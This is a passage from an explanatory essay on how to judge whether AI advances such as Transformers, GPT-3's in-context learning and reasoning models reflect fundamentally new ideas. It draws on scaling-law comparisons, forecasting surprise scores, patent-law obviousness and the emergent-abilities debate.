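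There is less evidence about modern recurrent designs. The LSTM in the comparison follows a recipe from 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues excluded its recent successors, so their result is weak evidence of how the best recurrent networks now scale. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) adds a recurrent memory to a Transformer and reports lower error across a range of budgets. In one comparison with 24 layers, the error fell from 0.699 to 0.695 bits per byte of text. This shifts the curve, but the reported results do not establish that its slope changed. Chen and colleagues cite work on looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers several times. In that work, more recurrence made results worse once the researchers had chosen the best model size and amount of data. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, reusing the same weights changed only the constant.

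### Extrapolation, tuning and small models

The 3,360-fold figure relies on LSTM runs of up to about 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budget it describes. In a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation, one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate calls this "heroically extrapolating". He agrees that the experiment supports scale dependence, but he doesn't want to depend on one study. The essay quotes an earlier version of the result, which was more than 20,000-fold. That version used a larger budget, about 10^23 FLOP, which explains part of the drop but probably not all.

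Small errors in the exponents have large effects when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The confidence intervals on each exponent are at most 0.001, but they don't account for poor tuning or a line that bends beyond the measured range. Theory can't yet replace these measurements, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists predicting how exponents and constants depend on the choice of algorithm among the field's open problems.

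The conclusion that two changes produced most of the gain is more robust than the estimate of the total, because it held in all these variations. But it covers only the inventions the researchers included. They ran no experiments on the choice of training text, which Patel and Han credit for most recent progress in pretraining, and they left out reasoning training.

Poor tuning can create a false difference in slope, usually because researchers tune their new method carefully and run the old one with default settings. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended setting for dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and 5.9 without dropout. On their fitted LSTM curve, that improvement equals the gain from roughly eight times the compute, which is about the size of the measured gap between the LSTM and the Transformer at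 a loss of 5.3. They removed the dropout, but other settings may still have held the LSTM back. For example, error signals in its training reached back over only 32 tokens, while the Transformers could learn from all 128. The short passages may also have held the Transformers back, since they seem to benefit most from passages much longer than 128 tokens.

Poor tuning can also hide a real difference. When Chen and colleagues gave their rescaled Transformer the settings that suited the standard one, its better exponent disappeared. They suggest that earlier researchers missed such effects by not tuning each design separately. So a report that an architecture leaves the exponent unchanged needs as much scrutiny as a report of a change.

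A method with a better exponent can look worse in a small test. If the exponents are again 0.08 and 0.10, and the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, the two methods draw level at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, the new one needs about one-thirteenth as much compute, but a laboratory that tests ideas only at 10^18 FLOP would reject it. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales, so the Transformer may have been at risk of being rejected this way. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small models, but the benefit shrank as compute grew until it was better not to filter.

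The best protection is to predict the result of a larger run before making it. Chen and colleagues fitted their lines between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest of those budgets. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They estimate that the new design reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 at that scale, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. The successful prediction makes the change in slope much more credible, though 10^25 FLOP is still about four orders of magnitude beyond the larger run. They also report that the model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about 20 times less compute, but the two models were trained on different data, so that comparison is weak evidence about the slope.

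A judge who wants to use the exponent as a test of novelty should therefore set a minimum effect in advance. One reasonable rule is that the gain must grow by a factor of at least 1.5 for each tenfold rise in the old method's compute, over at least three measured tenfold rises. The rescaling step fails because its effect is too small. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows fast enough, but the experiments cover too short a range, so it only probably passes. The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction could pass at large budgets even though it only repaired a badly chosen ratio, so the judge also has to ask what caused the change. The Transformer removed a restriction on how information moves through a network. This gives some support to the claim that it used a new principle, and more support to forecasters who treat its arrival as a break in the trend.

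## Measuring surprise to earlier researchers

A steeper scaling line surprises anyone who extrapolated the old one. Many advances have no scaling line, but we can still ask whether competent people at an earlier date would have expected them. Memory is unreliable here, but forecasters have recorded probabilities about AI for several years, and courts have decided a similar question about inventions for much longer.

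### Three kinds of surprise

A method can surprise people because nobody had thought of it. It can also surprise people who knew of it and thought it wouldn't work, or people who knew it worked but didn't expect it to achieve so much.

Surprise that a method exists is closest to what Christiano meant by a qualitatively new idea. Surprise that a method works is weaker evidence of a new idea. Many researchers felt it in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest, although neural networks were decades old. They may still have learned something important, such as how much data the method needs. Surprise at how much a method can do requires no new idea, and some people put GPT-3's few-shot results in this category.

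Nearly all recorded forecasts are about how well a method will perform, because questions about test scores are easy to write. It is hard to ask whether anyone will invent a particular method, because the question tends to reveal the method. One solution is to have a panel list the approaches that might succeed and assign a probability to each, with some left over for "none of these". If the approach that succeeds isn't on the list, its inventors had an idea that the panel lacked.

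### The surprise score

A judge can measure surprise in five steps:

1. Fix the date, which should be the date of the baseline.
2. Fix the panel, for example machine-learning researchers or professional forecasters.
3. Fix the question, with a deadline and a rule for what counts as success.
4. Find the probability p that the panel wrote down before the result. Don't ask people what they remember thinking.
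5. Calculate the surprise score in bits:

S = −log2(p).

An event the panel thought 50% likely scores 1 bit, one at 25% scores 2 bits, one at 10% scores 3.3, and one at 1% scores 6.6. Each extra bit is like one more coin toss coming up heads. Scores for several results can be added only if the results are independent, or if the panel gave each probability knowing the earlier results.

For a test score, p should be the probability of a result at least as good as the actual one, since any exact score is unlikely. Forecasters often publish only a median. If the result beats the median, p is at most 50%, so the surprise is at least 1 bit. If they also give a 90% interval that leaves 5% on each side, and the result lies above it, p is at most 5%, so the surprise is at least 4.3 bits.

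A method can score high on surprise without being a new idea. If a panel spreads its probability evenly over 100 known methods, whichever one succeeds will score 6.6 bits, even though the panel had thought of all of them. So it matters whether the method was on the panel's list, as well as what it scored.

### Christiano's guess about 1990

Christiano made an informal estimate of this kind in his 2016 post, imagining someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way that an AGI might work. He thought this person could easily have put 10–20% on the cluster of methods he calls prosaic, which is 2.3 to 3.3 bits of surprise. If the question had been what a prosaic AGI would look like, he thought the figure could have been 20–40%, or 1.3 to 2.3 bits.

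If he is right, AGI built by deep learning would be about as surprising to someone in 1990 as two or three coin tosses all coming up heads. Deep learning's success so far falls short of AGI, so it should have surprised that person even less. Deep learning as a whole would then not count as a fundamental new insight against a 1990 baseline, and anyone looking for such an insight within it would have to name something narrower, such as attention. The estimate also weakens the argument that the next great advance will need a new idea because the last one did.

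Narrower claims can score much higher. Suppose the person in 1990 put 15% on the whole cluster, and gave 1% of that share to a network that learns by predicting the next word of a very large body of text. That method would then have a probability of 0.15%, or 9.4 bits of surprise. Two people may therefore agree completely about what people believed in 1990, but disagree about whether the current approach was foreseeable or astonishing, because one is judging the cluster and the other the specific method.

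The estimate is weak evidence. Christiano made it 26 years later, knowing that neural networks had come to dominate the field. He was guessing what somebody could have thought, and he cited no forecast from 1990.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

Recorded forecasts are more useful. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group at Berkeley opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. Steinhardt (2022) reviewed the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

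The best system solved 6.9% of the problems when the contest opened. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%, far outside the 90% interval. The surprise score was therefore at least 4.3 bits. Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were careless, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question and the website limited how much uncertainty they could express. But the forecaster Eli Lifland, who had published his own predictions, thought it 90% likely that, even without that limit, the result would have been above his 95th percentile.

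The result was surprising mostly because it came so soon. The same forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, so measured against their 2025 forecast, the result scores only about 1 bit. Steinhardt had also paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a prediction about 2026. The result was around the 75th percentile of that prediction, which gives 2 bits.

Google published the 2022 result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

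These forecasts can't show whether Minerva's methods were surprising, because nobody had asked the forecasters about methods. A commenter on Steinhardt's review recalled that in 2021 the only results on MATH came from GPT-2 with further training and from GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Neither model wrote out its reasoning or chose the most common of many answers. Minerva did both, and Google had trained it further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material. Those additions appeared or matured within a year, but they didn't change the architecture or the basic training objective.

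Steinhardt's forecast for the following year is better evidence about methods, because he recorded his reasons as well as his numbers. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that accuracy reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his prediction. He had listed most of the causes in advance, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more text. So neither the score nor the methods surprised him much. When forecasters record the causes they expect, readers can judge surprise at the methods separately from surprise at the score.

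Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he thought they were even worse at predicting AI than the forecasters on Hypermind, partly because of informal conversations. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do. When experts later made formal predictions, they did fairly well. He attributed some of the difference to effort, and some to the possibility that the experts who took part were better informed.

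### Forecasting panels since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events in general). It gives the probabilities each group assigned to what later happened, so anyone can calculate the scores.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
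|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

Superforecasters were more surprised than the experts every time, which may be partly because they didn't know about recent work. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's score. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about Minerva before they made their forecasts.

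The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Measured against the 2026 forecast, that is at least 1 bit of surprise, but we can't calculate how much more from the median alone.

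The jump may also look bigger than it was. A reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 hard problems. The top four earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different ones, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, so a surprise score for this question depends on which set of problems one uses.

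A later LEAP round asked about the 80% time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the highest figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

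Mathematics seems to have produced the largest surprises. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, but mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, so it would score 3.8 bits if the proof holds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve it by 2040. Success would score 0.7 bits on that question, which is more lenient because it has a later deadline and counts substantial help.

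Other forecasters were much less surprised. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming benchmark and underestimated it on a cybersecurity one. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress overall than actually occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

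A statement that AI progress "surprised the experts" means little unless it names the experts. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. An average over the panel can hide a minority who predicted the result. That minority matters more than the majority when the question is whether an idea already existed, because one person having written it down is enough to show that it did.

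A miss may also reflect poor forecasting. An analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Metaculus's community forecast only narrowly beat chance in one tournament on AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended trends, although not all the questions were about AI. It therefore makes sense to score the trend line alongside the panel. If the trend predicted a result and the panel didn't, the miss probably reflects the panel's pessimism more than a new method.

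A forecaster can get the ideas right and still be surprised by the speed of progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, which estimated when AI developers would have enough computation for AGI and centred its estimates on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the report was right about the importance of scaling but that its date was about twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check the date yet. If it comes early because companies bought computation faster than Cotra expected, her error won't be evidence of a new insight.

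### The patent-law standard

American patent law has a formal version of the surprise test. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious at the relevant date to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". Courts assume that this imaginary person knows all the relevant earlier work, and they decide how much training she has. In *KSR v. Teleflex*, a 2007 Supreme Court case about car pedals, she had a degree in mechanical engineering or equivalent experience, and knew about pedal controls.

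This avoids a difficulty with real panels, whose members may not have read the latest paper. But an imaginary person can't give a probability. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a case about a plough, the Supreme Court told judges to establish what earlier work contained, how the invention differed from it, and what level of skill was ordinary. They could then consider objective signs, such as commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and the failure of others.

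In AI, commercial success is weak evidence of a new insight, because a company may win through its computing budget or its existing customers. The failure of others is better evidence if they had the same resources. Researchers who failed with neural networks in 1990 had computers far too slow for the networks of 2012, so their failure doesn't show that an idea was missing.

The patent in *KSR* combined two familiar parts, an electronic sensor and an adjustable pedal. The Court held that such a combination is likely to be obvious when it "does no more than yield predictable results". It added that an invention may also be obvious if skilled people had only "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions" to try and one of them worked as they expected. This reasoning could apply to a laboratory that tests a few known formulas for the step between a network's layers and gets the modest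 improvement it expected.

The Court reached the opposite result in *United States v. Adams*, which it decided on the same day as *Graham*, and upheld the patent. Bert Adams had built a battery from known materials, but earlier work suggested that it wouldn't be practical, and experts did not believe it would work. An invention made from old parts can therefore be non-obvious if skilled people had good reason to expect it to fail.

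By this standard, the Transformer's use of attention without recurrence seems to have been a fairly natural thing to try for translation by 2017. It was far harder to predict how well much larger Transformers would later perform. Patent lawyers may use unexpectedly good results as evidence that an invention was not obvious, which combines surprise at a method with surprise at its performance. Combining the two may be reasonable when deciding whom to reward, but it is a poor way to decide whether AGI needs new ideas.

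### Hindsight and simultaneous discovery

People who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated this in a 1975 study of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Participants estimated the chances of various outcomes before the visits and tried to recall their estimates afterwards. They tended to remember their estimates as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. The Court in *KSR* also warned judges about hindsight. An AI researcher who says in 2026 that everyone knew language models would learn mathematics may be sincere but wrong.

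Written forecasts prevent this error only if people read them correctly. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that one set of published figures might not be probabilities, because the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario. Someone can expect 30% of a panel to choose a scenario without giving that scenario a 30% chance. If the commenter is right, −log2 of those figures would not measure surprise.

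For dates with no recorded forecasts, an AI system might replace the missing panel. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers test forecasting systems by giving them snapshots of past data and rerunning old questions. In principle, one could ask a system with no information from after 1990 how AGI might work. But later information easily leaks in, and removing later news articles isn't enough if the model learned the outcome during training. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests.

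Near-simultaneous discovery also provides evidence from before hindsight sets in. If several groups independently arrive at the same idea within a short time, other competent people could probably have found it too. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently, including calculus. American courts sometimes treat independent invention at about the same time as a sign that an invention was obvious.

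The groups must be independent, since researchers hear about one another's work long before it is published. Facebook and Google removed recurrence from translation models within weeks of each other in 2017, but they replaced it with different methods, so the idea they shared was doing without recurrence. That idea was clearly in reach, but the case that attention alone was in reach is weaker. A gap of decades between discoveries suggests that an idea was not in easy reach. Gallager and Pearl arrived at belief propagation twenty years apart, so the second discovery does not show that a typical researcher in 1962 would have made the first.

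## In-context learning in GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is probably the clearest case of a new ability without a new method. It could often do a task when given a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's, so whether it involved a new insight depends on whether discovering what an old method can do counts as one.

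### What OpenAI kept and what it scaled

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used almost the same architecture as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and trained it in the same way to predict the next token. Their one architectural change was to alternate ordinary attention layers with layers in which tokens attend only to part of the text, similar to those in the earlier Sparse Transformer. They trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters.

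At the time, engineers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead described the task in the prompt and compared three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", and a case to complete. The one-shot setting adds one worked example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100.

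The table gives few-shot accuracy for four of the eight models. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. In the symbol task, the model has to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

| Task | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.1% | 51.6% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Removing inserted symbols | 4.2% | 11.0% | 27.3% | 67.2% |
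| Two-digit addition | 4.5% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 80.4% |

On the symbol task, the largest model scored 8% with no examples in the prompt, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such strings are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, so Brown and colleagues concluded that the model seemed to learn this task from the prompt. They also searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

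GPT-3 also failed at some simple tasks. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word, and it did no better than chance (49.4%) on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

### What GPT-2 had already shown

The idea of describing a task in the prompt predates GPT-3. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 read a document and answer questions about it. GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a reading test marked out of 100, and matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. GPT-3 later scored 81.5 with no examples in the prompt and 85.0 with several.

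Most other results from GPT-2 were much weaker, such as 4% on a set of real search questions. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called zero- and few-shot learning "surprising behavior" that was mostly absent in GPT-2. Brown and colleagues were less surprised, because they had trained GPT-3 partly to test whether in-context learning would improve with scale, as prediction error does. By contrast, Bisk and colleagues argued in 2020 that expanding hardware and data further was "not the path forward" on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. The best score was then 68%, and GPT-3 reached 86% with examples in its prompt.

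### Induction heads

Brown and colleagues could not explain how in-context learning works. The best-supported partial explanation is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is "Mr Pell sneezed. Mr", and each word or full stop is one token. The model can predict "Pell" as follows:

1. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector for "Pell" now also records that "Mr" came just before.
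2. In a later layer, the induction head processes the final "Mr". Its query matches the key of any token that followed an earlier "Mr", so most of the attention goes to "Pell".
3. The value from that position carries the identity of the token, and the head raises the probability that "Pell" comes next.

The second step uses the result of the first, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. It works for any pair of tokens, including a name that never appeared in the training text.

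Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that a looser version of this mechanism, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning in 34 Transformers during training by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap widened abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the gap widened at that time instead.

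"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that removing induction heads from small models sharply reduced in-context learning. For large models, the paper has only correlations. Its measure of in-context learning also includes every way earlier text helps prediction, so the results don't show that induction heads let GPT-3 add numbers.

Later experiments extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three language models and had them predict artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it may have had another mechanism. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On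 the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how the heads form in a very simple Transformer and found that the training time required grows with the square of the length of the text.

### Learning inside the forward pass

A more ambitious proposal is that the network imitates a learning algorithm while it reads the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new x. A conventional program could fit a line y = wx by gradient descent. Starting from w = 0, one step on half the squared error, with step size η, gives

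w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction is

wx = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

This has the same form as linear attention without the normalisation, with the new x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 gives w = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. An attention layer can therefore carry out a step of gradient descent without changing any of the network's own weights.

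*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the research behind this idea. Several groups trained Transformers on problems of this kind and found that the models approximated gradient descent or related methods. Ahn and colleagues proved that, in a simplified case, the best possible Transformer performs one step of gradient descent, rescaled to suit the data, and that each additional layer can perform another.

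These results concern small networks and linear problems, and they don't establish that GPT-3 works the same way. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed another account, in which in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. Roughly, the examples help the model identify which task from its training it now faces. Brown and colleagues had already asked in 2020 whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training. They suspected that it learned word unscrambling from the prompt, whereas it must have learned translation during training.

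Researchers have not settled how in-context learning works. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that giving a Transformer block a prompt has the same effect as omitting the prompt and making a small change to the block's feed-forward weights. But the equivalence doesn't show that the change resembles good learning, and the paper describes the mechanisms of in-context learning as "still largely unknown". Much of the research still uses artificial data. For example, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied a model trained on sequences generated from randomly chosen tables of transition probabilities.

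### The dispute over emergent abilities

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% in the second-largest model to 80% in the largest. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of similar cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

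In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p^10.

| Accuracy per token, p | Perfect answers, p^10 | Average number of wrong tokens |
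|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the rise look even more abrupt, because at p = 50% a model has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

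Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, arithmetic performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

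The metric probably exaggerated the jump in GPT-3's addition scores, but it may not explain all of the increase. If we treat a three-digit sum as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score. For the scores in the earlier table, that gives about 18%, 21%, 44% and 93%, which is still a steep rise after a flat start. The estimate is rough because some sums have four digits, tokens can contain several digits, and errors are not independent.

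Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation of the jumps, which also occur in multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, and that the jumps they examined in another model family disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous measure of error in the model's probabilities.

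*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. In a test with four equally common answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average error of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% has an average error of 0.75, though neither uses any information from the questions. The paper argues that some abilities appear only once a model's prediction error falls below a certain level, and that continuous metrics do not remove this threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists tasks that it says still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

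Other researchers doubt that these are separate abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute these abilities to in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language combined. If they are right, in-context learning is the main thing to explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says researchers still dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly.

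This dispute matters to forecasters, who want to know whether they can predict what large models will do by testing small ones. It matters much less for judging novelty, because whether the improvement was sudden or gradual, OpenAI got it by enlarging a known design.

### Insight by invention and by discovery

One view is that nobody invented anything to make GPT-3, so it does not violate the no-new-insights criterion. With enough computing power, a competent programmer could have started from GPT-2's code in 2019 and built something close to GPT-3. GPT-3's prediction error also stayed close to the scaling law that OpenAI had fitted to smaller models.

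Later results on the Word in Context test support this view. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have failed the test because of its architecture or training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which was much larger but had no such change, later scored above chance, so even GPT-3's developers had overestimated the need for a new method.

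The opposing view is that the discovery was itself a new idea about intelligence, that a network trained only to predict text can become a general learner of tasks. If a theorist had derived this in 2015, many researchers would have called it a deep insight, and it seems arbitrary not to call it one because it came from an experiment. Röntgen's discovery of X-rays also came from an experiment, with equipment that other physicists already had.

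This is a good argument, but the discovery was narrower than it sounds. Brown and colleagues cite work from 2001 and 2016 that trained systems on many tasks so that the systems could quickly adapt to a new one. The new finding was that ordinary text could replace a purpose-built collection of tasks, and GPT-2 had already given some evidence of that. The proposed mechanisms also make the discovery look less radical, since copying a pattern and taking a step of gradient descent are both old ideas. It could look more radical if researchers find a stranger mechanism in large models.

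Christiano's wording gives some support to each view. If "prosaic" means that people can build the system without qualitatively new ideas, then the only test is what its builders need to know in advance. OpenAI did not need to understand in-context learning to build GPT-3, so an AGI built the same way would be prosaic. But he also wrote of an AGI that "doesn't reveal" fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, which concerns what people learn from the system. By that wording, a discovery made by studying an AGI could make it non-prosaic, even if its builders had only enlarged an old model.

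The first reading fits the rest of his post better, because he expected people to learn a lot from a prosaic AGI. But on this reading, an AGI can be prosaic even if nobody predicted its abilities or understands how they work. A 2018 prediction that few-shot learning would require a new method would have been wrong, although researchers did still have something important to learn about text prediction.

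## Reasoning models and new ways to spend compute

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The best-known early example is o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI had built GPT-3 by enlarging a known design and training it in the same way as before. Developers of reasoning models also kept the design, but they added a stage of training and let the model use far more computation for each answer. People still disagree about whether such models count as a new kind of system.

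### One update from four attempts

The added stage is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program compares mathematical answers with known ones and runs tests on code, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method, group relative policy optimisation, comes from the company's earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and attempt i receives a reward r(i). Its advantage, which says how strongly to reinforce it, is

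A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If g(i) is the change in the parameters that would make attempt i more likely, the update moves the parameters in the direction

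(1/4) × (1.73 g(1) − 0.58 g(2) − 0.58 g(3) − 0.58 g(4)).

Suppose the model can take four approaches to the problem, gives each a 25% chance, and happens to try each once. If each approach has its own adjustable score, a step of size 1 raises the successful approach's score by 0.43 and lowers each of the others by 0.14. The model now takes the successful approach 37% of the time and each of the others 21% of the time. Real training repeats much smaller steps thousands of times.

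Older methods compare each attempt with the prediction of a second network, called a critic. Using the group's average instead makes the critic unnecessary and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, saves the memory it would occupy. DeepSeek also limits how far one update can change the probability of an attempt and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

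Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake in the middle and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake too. The reward doesn't constrain the content of the reasoning, which affects how much people can rely on reading it to monitor the model.

If the attempts in a group all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups of 16. This training therefore depends on a model that can already solve some of the problems, which developers get from pretraining.

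### From AlphaZero to DeepSeek-R1

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way in 2017, with no human games to copy. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that the program played against itself, and a neural network guided its search through possible moves. The rules of the game provided the check by determining who won.

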